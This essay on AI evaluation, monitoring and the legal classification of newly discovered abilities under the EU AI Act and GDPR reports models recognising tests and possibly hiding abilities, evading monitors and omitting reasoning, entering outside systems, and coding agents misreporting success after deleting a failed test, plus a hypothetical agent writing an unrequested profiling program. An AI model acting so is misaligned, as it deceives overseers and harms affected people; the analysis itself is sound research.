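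*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

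In the worst case, a model would hide an ability whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 90% of the tests, 300 clean trials would provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 10%. If it recognised all of them, no number of trials would reveal the ability. None of these studies shows that models routinely hide abilities in this way. Anthropic judged in August that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that it might be wrong and that test recognition might be more common than it believed.

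Test recognition is a more direct problem for an assessor who measures tendencies. A chatbot that recognizes a test may avoid mentioning a customer's job loss during it but mention it elsewhere. The problem does not arise for the electricity forecaster, because it receives only readings and returns only numbers.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test recognition as one reason outsiders should not examine only the final version of a model shortly before release. The company wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into this business, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument also holds for abilities. An evaluator who has followed a model through training can see when an ability appeared and what preceded it.

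### Watching the system in use

If every test misses an ability, someone may still notice it later. AISI calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

For language models, some of this evidence is getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is models' need to write down intermediate steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about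 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

A company that relies on its logs to discover a model's abilities may miss those the model uses without writing out its reasoning. Suppose the supplier's chatbot works out from a customer's messages that the customer has lost a job. An older model might have written this inference in its reasoning, where an employee could find it, but a newer one may make it without writing it down, so the log would contain only the chatbot's offer of a payment plan.

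Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Newer models are also better at evading monitors in tests that instruct them to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

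In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) expressed doubts about how much a developer's own monitoring would catch. They examined Anthropic's case, made in its August report, that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and unpublished examples led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

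The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, a new ability could make the finding outdated even if all the safeguards work as well as before.

Searching logs is easier when people know what to look for, but it can still miss incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR.

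It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A program can easily find web addresses, but nobody could have written a similar filter for an ability that had not been identified. Even with a clear target, one incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

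Logs can also show how often a known problem occurs in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. This is a tendency rather than a new ability, and at that rate a random sample of 150 sessions would have a 95% chance of including a case. Detecting a rare ability would require a far larger sample, and the people reading the logs would have to recognise it.

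Drift measures compare a system's behaviour over time without anyone having to read the logs. A simple one is

D = ½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of actions of type i in a reference month and q<sub>i</sub> is the share now. Suppose a supplier's agent spent 70% of its actions on bills and 30% on meters in January. In June it spends 55% on bills, 30% on meters and 15% on running a program that it wrote itself. D is then 15%, and an alarm set at 10% would prompt somebody to ask what the program does.

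Other measures combine several aspects of behaviour into one score. Rath's Agent Stability Index, proposed in 2026, includes the consistency of an agent's answers and its patterns of tool use. This is convenient, but it can make an important change look small. If an index averages ten measures that all start at 1 and one falls to 0.5, the index falls only to 0.95.

Drift measures work only for acquired abilities that change what the system does. When the analyst discovered that the forecasts reveal which homes are empty, the model's outputs stayed the same, so D would have been zero. A provider whose agent does change in use needs some record of that drift. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

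Users are the remaining source of evidence. They try far more prompts than any assessor, and they were the first to notice that GPT-3 could reason step by step and that Claude could name the author of an unpublished draft. But those users wanted to tell people what they had found because it was entertaining or alarming. A salesperson who discovers that the forecasts show when customers are at home may just use them to time calls better, without reporting the discovery.

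## When does a new ability change a system's class under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider states, so a new ability alone usually doesn't change the system's class. When a salesperson starts using the demand forecasts to find out who is at home, for example, the system has a new use but probably stays in the same class. A few of the Act's provisions do depend on ability, including a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026.

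### How the Act classifies a system

Both routes into the high-risk class depend on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its own documents. Annex III lists systems "intended to be used" for tasks such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and the route for regulated products includes AI intended as a safety component.

The consequences of a failure can also affect a system's class. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk dates, also rewrote the definition of a safety component. It now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. Suppose grid engineers start using the electricity model's forecasts to choose which districts to disconnect in a shortage. A bad forecast could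 now endanger people, which is an argument for treating the model as a safety component even though its manual never mentions safety. But under Annex III, the system must still be intended for that role. In any case, the model has gained no new ability, and the change comes from how much people rely on its forecasts.

For changes after sale, the rules depend on whether the system is already high-risk. If it is, the provider has to ask whether the change is a substantial modification. The definition in Article 3(23) comes down to this:

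substantial modification = change after sale AND not foreseen in the first assessment AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed).

"Compliance" here means meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same customer. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

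If a company changes the purpose of a system that is not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, the company becomes the system's provider under Article 25(1)(c), with all the provider's duties. A company can also become the provider of a system that is already high-risk by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

Recital 128 refers to an established idea in EU product law. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a non-binding handbook on that law, treats a product as new after a software update if three conditions all hold:

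- The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased, because of the update.
- Somebody makes the updated product available, or puts it into service if the relevant law covers that step.

The AI Act's definition does not mention an increase in risk. Suppose an update to a high-risk fault detector has only one effect, which is to lower the share of faults it misses from 5% to 3%. Under the *Blue Guide* it is still the same product, because the risk has not increased. Under the Act, it depends on whether an improvement "affects" compliance. Requiring a new assessment for every improvement would be odd, so the *Blue Guide*'s approach seems better here. But if the update also lets the detector show which homes are empty, the nature of the hazard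 has arguably changed, even though measured performance has only improved.

CERRE applies the Act's definition of a substantial modification to the retailer's hiring tool. The tool's conformity assessment covered ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE considers a substantial modification likely if the retailer also uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds video analysis. It is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the tool for all vacancies, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Lowering the cut-off can change the tool's risks even though it requires no new code or data.

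Much therefore depends on what the provider foresaw at the first assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment's scope. A provider that describes many future changes has more work at the start but will need fewer new assessments later. Identical updates to two identical systems could thus have different legal results if only one provider planned for the update.

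The analyst's discovery fits none of these rules, because nobody had updated the model or given it a new purpose.

### Where abilities do count

A system's abilities matter when its provider is vague about its purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines would then treat high-risk uses as intended, particularly if the system's abilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out credit decisions in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this if the provider's own examples show the system ranking loan applicants.

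Suppose a company sells an assistant for "any office task", and two years later users find that it can estimate people's incomes from their emails. Judging creditworthiness is now a feasible and foreseeable use, which strengthens the case for classing the assistant as high-risk even though the model and its marketing have not changed. On a strict reading, the assistant was high-risk from the start because it was marketed so broadly, and the discovery only made this clearer. The company could avoid the problem by clearly excluding such uses in all its material.

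The guidelines are not final. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies, the consultation on the draft was to run until 23 July 2026, followed by formal adoption. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered several new developments under the Act on 24 November but did not report a final version.

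Guidelines on substantial modification and on who becomes a provider seem to be at an earlier stage. In June, CERRE listed both as still in development at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act. Even final guidelines on classification will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

Ability can also matter through the exemption in Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

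- It is intended to perform a narrow procedural task.
- It is intended to improve the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It is intended to detect patterns in earlier decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It is intended to prepare for one of the assessments listed in Annex III.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the exemption could be narrower under the draft guidelines than many providers expect.

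The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or finances. The four conditions concern what the provider intends, but the profiling rule applies if the system "performs" profiling, so its actual behaviour matters. For example, a bank might use a tool to sort loan applications into folders by type of loan. If the tool starts putting applicants who seem short of money into a separate folder after an update, it is evaluating their finances and loses the exemption, even if the manual still describes it as a filing tool.

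A latent ability is harder to classify. Suppose a probe could read applicants' health from the tool's activations, but neither the tool nor the bank uses that information to evaluate applicants. It would be hard to argue that the tool performs profiling. On that reading, its class would change only when the tool or the bank started using the information that way.

The profiling rule only removes an exemption from systems already on the Annex III list. The electricity forecaster is not on that list, so it could profile every customer without becoming high-risk.

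Article 5 bans some uses altogether. Most of the original eight bans depend on what somebody does with a system or intends it to do. For example, one covers systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data in order to infer their race. The network that Song and Shmatikov trained to tell men from women in photographs would probably not fall under this ban merely because a second classifier could predict race from its internal features.

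The European Parliament and Council took a different approach in the ninth ban, which covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to create such material. Nor may it sell a system for other purposes if three things are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
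- Users can get this output without significantly modifying the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output and correct misuse.

The rule for deployers is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to create such material.

Under this ban, the discovery of a new ability can change a system's legal position even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose an advertising company's image editor turns out to undress people in photographs after a series of prompts that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Once users publish the prompts, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, so the provider needs effective safeguards to keep selling the editor. A provider that runs the editor on its own website can add them quickly. One that has released the model for download has less control, and the lawmakers accept that what counts as a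 reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. The position of copies that customers bought before the discovery is less clear, because the ban applies to providers when they sell the system or put it into service.

The European Commission can also respond to a new ability by amending Annex III. It reviews the listed uses every year and can add others, subject to conditions in the Act. Adding a use would change the class of every system intended for it, so this route suits a common problem better than an unusual ability discovered in one company's forecaster.

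### The electricity model in four situations

Assume the provider first sells the electricity model in 2028, when the duties for Annex III systems already apply. The model's manual limits it to forecasting demand and finding faults, and it starts outside the high-risk class. The table gives the likely result in four situations.

| Situation | Does the class change? | Who is the provider? | Main uncertainty |
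|---|---|---|---|
| The ability is latent and nobody uses it | No | The company that sold the model | Very little, if the manual is narrow |
| Staff have seen the pattern | No | The company that sold the model | When an informal use becomes a new purpose |
| The supplier uses it to set credit terms | Probably yes | Probably the electricity supplier | Whether a customer's use can change the "intended purpose" |
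| An update from the provider adds the ability | Only if the purpose changes too | The company that sold the model | Which features and claims amount to a new purpose |

If the forecasts could reveal who is ill but nobody has noticed or used this ability, the system's purpose is still forecasting and fault-finding, so its class stays the same. This would be true even if a published study showed that similar models encode information about illness. The AI Act does not require the provider of such a model to look for the ability, because the duty to manage risks throughout a system's life applies only to high-risk systems.

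Suppose an analyst uses a system's new ability to chart which homes are likely empty, and shows the chart to colleagues. They now know about the ability, but their knowing does not give the system a new purpose. Even if the sales department uses the chart to time its calls, the system's class stays the same, because Annex III does not list marketing. Data protection law may still restrict what the department does.

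The result could differ if another department used the same chart. For example, the personnel department might use it to check whether employees who are also customers are at home when on sick leave. Monitoring workers' behaviour is a listed use, so doing this as a settled practice could make the system high-risk. Article 5 could also apply if the sales department used the chart to find people who had lost their jobs and pushed them into harmful contracts. The article bans systems that exploit a person's social or economic situation, but only if they materially distort the person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

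The supplier could use the system to set credit terms, asking customers who seem to have lost their jobs for a deposit and letting the others pay after they have used the electricity. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness because, according to a recital, such assessments affect people's access to money and to essential services such as electricity. The exemption in Article 6(3) would not apply, because the system profiles people by evaluating their finances.

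The supplier would then probably become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). It would have to carry out a conformity assessment and meet the other requirements for high-risk systems. Since it also uses the system, it would need to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts, and update the assessment if relevant details changed. Uuk reports that the European Commission is consulting on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

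The doubt arises because the definition of intended purpose refers to the provider's own documents, and the supplier has not written any. Arguably, the supplier has only misused a forecasting tool without changing its intended purpose. But Article 25(1)(c) expressly applies to deployers, and it would rarely apply to them if they could avoid it by writing nothing down. A rule that staff must consult the model before setting payment terms looks like a new purpose, while the case is much weaker if one employee looks at the chart once before phoning a customer.

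The company that sold the model would no longer count as the provider of this system. Under the 2026 amendments, it would have to cooperate with the supplier, hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties would not apply if the company had clearly specified that customers must not turn the model into a high-risk system. The supplier might then be unable to get what it needs for a conformity assessment, in which case it would have to stop using the model for credit decisions. It is also unclear whether "known limitations and failure modes" include an ability that works well but nobody wanted.

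The supplier would also have to consider the ban on social scoring. The ban covers systems that score people over time on their behaviour or inferred characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. An electricity deposit is at least related to electricity use, but the ban would be much more likely to apply if the supplier sold the scores to a mortgage lender.

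**Abilities added by an update.** The provider releases a version that reads consumption every minute, and the forecasts now reveal which homes are empty. The system's class stays the same if its purpose does. The update also doesn't require a new assessment as a substantial modification, because that rule covers only systems that are already high-risk. If the provider adds and advertises a "payment risk" score for each household, the purpose changes, and the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the new version.

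Many cases fall in between. For example, the provider might add an unlabelled column to the output that closely tracks missed payments, and its sales staff might mention this to customers. Their statements count as evidence of the system's purpose but are harder for an authority to find than a brochure.

If the model had already been high-risk, for instance because it supported decisions on load distribution, the provider would have to check whether the new ability affects compliance. The risk management rules require providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If revealing empty homes creates a serious risk that the first assessment did not cover, there is a good argument that the update is a substantial modification.

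### Abilities that come to light without a change

For a high-risk system, discovering a new ability has some legal effect even if it does not count as a modification. The provider must keep its risk assessment up to date, and Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If the provider learns that a hiring tool reveals applicants' illnesses, it has to consider that risk. However, the monitoring is meant to check whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements, and a provider that tracks only accuracy and error rates may never notice the ability. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

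Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so the electricity model's provider has no duty under it to look for new abilities, and the supplier has no duty to report the analyst's discovery. Monitoring might have shown that the model was being used for credit decisions and therefore belonged in the high-risk class, but the duty to monitor begins only once the model is in that class.

Article 111(2) also exempts older systems. A high-risk system that was on the market before the rules for its type start to apply (2 December 2027 for Annex III systems) has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2031 without a conformity assessment. The exemption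 continues even if a researcher finds in 2029 that the tool infers applicants' health, because the design is the same.

Despite this exemption, the bans in Article 5 apply to old systems, and providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) refers only to significant changes in design, but a recital in the original Act also mentions significant changes of intended purpose. The difference would matter if the electricity supplier had bought its model in 2026 and started using it for credit decisions in 2029. The supplier could argue that the design is unchanged. An authority could answer that the supplier became the provider of a new high-risk system in 2029. The authority's reading seems more convincing, because the system was not high-risk when the exemption began.

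A change to one system can also affect others. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor of System A updates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The systems that rely on System A's risk scores may then perform worse, even though no vendor has made a change that requires a new assessment.

### What the authorities can do

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can intervene without waiting for a provider to report a change. Articles 79, 80 and 82 give them powers over different systems, but none of these powers fits the analyst's discovery well.

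Article 79 applies to any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a maximum of 15 working days. This works well against a supplier that uses an unassessed system to set credit terms. But if the forecaster only reveals who is away, the authority may find that it complies, because very few of the Act's rules apply to it.

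Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider that has used the Article 6(3) exemption. It can reclassify the bank's filing tool if the tool turns out to profile applicants. The provider faces a fine if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. It must have documented its reasons for using the exemption before selling the tool, and the authority can ask to see them. Article 80 does not apply to the electricity forecaster, which did not need the exemption because it was never on the Annex III list.

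Article 82 comes closest to dealing with an ability itself. If a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority can require the company to remove that risk. The authority would not have to show that anyone had changed the system, so it could act on a latent ability in a hiring tool that had passed every test. But this power covers only high-risk systems, so to act on the forecaster, an authority would need to show that another rule applies, such as a ban under Article 5 or a rule outside the AI Act.

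An authority also has to hear about the ability. Anyone may complain to it, but a customer whose absence shows up in a forecast is unlikely to know that it does. Some complaints would go instead to the AI Office, which is solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

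### Agents that find their own uses

The rules on changed purpose assume that a person or company decides what a system is for. CERRE concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is therefore poorly suited to an agent whose purpose in practice comes from its own behaviour, such as a general assistant that takes on high-risk tasks nobody deployed it for.

Suppose the electricity supplier tells an agent to reduce unpaid bills. The agent writes a program that estimates which customers have lost their jobs, and asks them for a deposit. This affects customers in the same way as the supplier's deliberate credit policy, but no manager chose to assess anyone's creditworthiness. The agent's provider could say it sold a general assistant, and the supplier could say it only set a harmless goal. It makes more sense to hold the supplier responsible, since it set the goal, gave the agent the data and could have read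 the program. The case for this would be stronger if the supplier found the program and let it run.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover agents and interconnected systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would stop a provider from splitting a credit assessment into harmless-looking steps and classifying each one separately. This coverage does not settle whose purpose counts when the agent chose the steps.

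Similar doubts arise when people use a general assistant for small parts of a high-risk task. CERRE's examples include personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills, and teachers who use one to write model answers before they grade exams by hand. If such help were enough to change the system's purpose, a company with 5,000 employees could become the provider of a high-risk system because one recruiter pasted in two CVs. But a rule that never counted such help would let a personnel department have an assistant compare every applicant without anyone ever assessing the tool.

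CERRE worries more about setting the threshold too low, which it thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. Microsoft, which sells such assistants, is among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, although CERRE states that the companies are not responsible for its contents. It is harder to dispute the paper's other point, that a general assistant usually has no first conformity assessment and therefore no record of an assessed purpose to compare with its later use.

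Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the actions it takes in other systems and the people whose rights it affects. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules. The same agent can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. They therefore advise providers to begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects.

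For the supplier's agent, such an inventory would probably catch the new program, because the program reads payment records and sends messages to customers. It would not reveal what people can infer about illness from the forecaster's outputs, since that ability involves no new action or connection.

Nannini and colleagues also consider it difficult to draw the line between adaptation that a provider anticipated and a substantial modification. Any sensible plan would probably cover a high-risk agent that learns to check meter readings before invoices, but probably not one that writes a program to judge customers' finances. An agent that gradually collects more notes on each customer is harder to place, because no single note marks the point where its behaviour went beyond the plan.

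As of early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in their behaviour during use. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, was still discussing whether to take up the subject of agents.

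## When does a new inference turn ordinary data into protected data?

The analyst's discovery leaves the electricity model in the same class under the AI Act, but it may change how the law treats the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies regardless of the software's intended purpose. It covers information about people who can be identified, and gives extra protection to data that reveal certain sensitive facts, such as health. Whether data identify someone or reveal such facts depends partly on what people can infer from them, so a new inference can bring data under stricter rules even when neither the data nor the software has changed.

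Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the electricity case, that is the power supplier, whose analyst made the discovery, rather than the company that sold the model.

### Who can identify the people in the data

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether data is personal depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the controller or anyone else. The relevant factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments, according to the text in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), a commentary on a leaked reform draft by the privacy campaign group noyb. Anonymous data can therefore become personal within a few years, even if the file itself hasn't changed.

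Suppose a company keeps 10,000 forum profiles without names. If an investigator needs four hours at $50 an hour to identify one person, identifying everybody costs $2 million. At $4 per profile, the upper cost Lermen and colleagues gave for their agent, it costs $40,000. The profiles are the same, but the lower cost makes it harder to argue that nobody is likely to identify the people behind them. The Court of Justice also considers whether the law prohibits the identification, so price alone does not decide whether the data is protected.

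The answer can also differ between two organisations that hold the same data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments, replaced the names with codes and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025).

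The Court found that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the coded comments were personal data for a recipient only if it could reasonably identify the authors. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's own position when it collects the data. The SRB could still identify the authors, so it had this duty even though Deloitte, the recipient, lacked a key.

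The electricity supplier would be in a similar position if it gave a research partner its readings with the names removed. The readings would still be personal data for the supplier, because it has the customer list, and it would have to tell customers about the partner. For the partner, the readings might be anonymous until it found a practical way to match them with people's holiday posts. The partner could then have duties under the GDPR without having received anything new. Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* concludes that organisations must periodically check whether their methods of disguising identities still work. That is a law firm's inference, but it fits Recital 26, which refers to technological developments.

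### When data reveal a sensitive fact

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Illness is the only fact the analyst noticed that belongs to one of these categories. Absence from home and unemployment are ordinary personal data, even though they might be more useful to a burglar or a lender.

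A company can often process ordinary data because it needs the data for a contract or has a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's. Neither reason is enough for health data, which a business usually needs explicit consent to use commercially.

The leading case on inferred facts, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded body had failed to submit a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission would have published most of the declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether data belong to a special category if they reveal a sensitive fact only through comparison or deduction.

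Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, which data can do indirectly. For health and sexual orientation it uses "concerning", which suggests a closer link. The Court refused to give the two groups different protection, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data also uses the word "reveal". It also reasoned that exempting indirect disclosure from the stricter rules would undermine the law's aim of a high level of protection. The Court therefore held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data.

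The Court's formal answer concerns publication and sexual orientation, but its reasoning is broader, and later rulings have built on it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the Court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even when it was only probable, not certain, that the customer was buying for personal use.

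These judgments do not set a minimum probability. Suppose 2% of households have someone ill at home, and a pattern in the forecasts appears in 80% of them and 10% of the others. The chance that a household with the pattern has someone ill is then

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%.

About six in seven of these households would have nobody ill, so the pattern alone probably doesn't "reveal" anyone's health. But a supplier that writes "probably ill" in a customer's file would have trouble defending itself on the grounds that the label is usually wrong.

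### Whether nearly all data would become sensitive

Critics object that a test based on possible inferences has no natural limit. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, considers Article 9 difficult to apply because, with AI, any data can become relevant to a sensitive fact. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) accuses the authorities of interpreting the GDPR so broadly that it has become a "law of everything". *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), by the privacy policy centre CIPL, adds that overly broad definitions divert limited compliance resources from the risks that matter most to people.

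The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gives the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime. The company could infer an illness the employee never disclosed and take it into account in promotions. noyb argues that people who keep such facts to themselves especially need protection, and says its own cases hardly ever involve directly revealed sensitive data. In one case, advertising systems inferred a woman's pregnancy and, after she lost the child, kept showing her products for the age the child would have reached.

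The critics have a good argument against treating every dataset as sensitive just because a future model might infer an illness from it. Under that approach, an electricity supplier would need an Article 9 exception to send bills. But the courier company actually made the inference, and the advertisers acted on theirs. A rule can cover these cases without covering every possible inference.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

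In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. This bill is separate from the one that postponed the dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules, and it has not become law.

The leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact about a specific person. It excluded facts that somebody could infer only by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, and noyb points out that this used the Court's 2022 wording to reach the opposite conclusion. Meter readings would almost certainly have stayed outside Article 9. The Commission dropped the change before publication (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB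 chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The European Commission says that under the published proposal's new definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. This resembles the SRB ruling, but noyb argued that the leaked version went further than the case law and that people would struggle to challenge an organisation's claim that it cannot identify them. If the data are not personal, the right to ask what the organisation holds does not apply.

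The member states have rejected this definition. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported that a February draft had already removed it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the current definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

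Another proposed change, an Article 9 exemption, matters more for latent abilities. The Commission wants it to cover special-category data that remain in an AI system although the company does not need them, provided the company takes measures to avoid collecting them and to remove them. In the leaked version, if removing the data required disproportionate effort, the company had to keep them from influencing outputs or reaching others. The exemption could help a supplier whose forecaster encodes illness internally, but it would help less if the forecasts themselves showed who was ill. White reports that the Council's position also allows some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards.

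The Council would also make it easier to use ordinary personal data for AI. noyb reads its text as a general presumption that companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process such data "in the context of AI". People could still object, but noyb considers the safeguards empty because they already apply to other processing. If noyb's reading is right, the change could help the supplier justify inferring absence or unemployment, but a legitimate interest alone would still not justify inferring illness.

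Negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees published a draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing GDPR and the Court's judgments apply.

### An inference that nobody uses

Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the supplier already processes personal data when it keeps the readings and runs the forecaster. It is harder to say whether Article 9 applies when the forecasts could reveal an illness but nobody has looked for one.

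The Lithuanian case supports a broad answer. The ethics commission had neither published anything about the official nor drawn a conclusion about their sexual orientation, and the Court considered only what publication was liable to disclose. Under the Meta judgment, it is also irrelevant whether the supplier wanted the information.

However, an unlimited number of people could have read the partner's name, and none would have needed special tools. The supplier's readings stay inside the company, and extracting an illness takes labelled examples and some analysis. It seems more reasonable to apply Article 9 once someone can obtain the fact without unusual effort, or has started trying to. On that reading, the legal position changes with what the supplier does:

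| What the supplier does | Is it processing personal data? | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores readings and forecasts demand | Yes | Probably not, though the case law leaves room for doubt |
| Charts which homes are empty | Yes | No, because absence is not a special category |
| Marks customers as probably ill | Yes | Yes, even if many of the marks are wrong |

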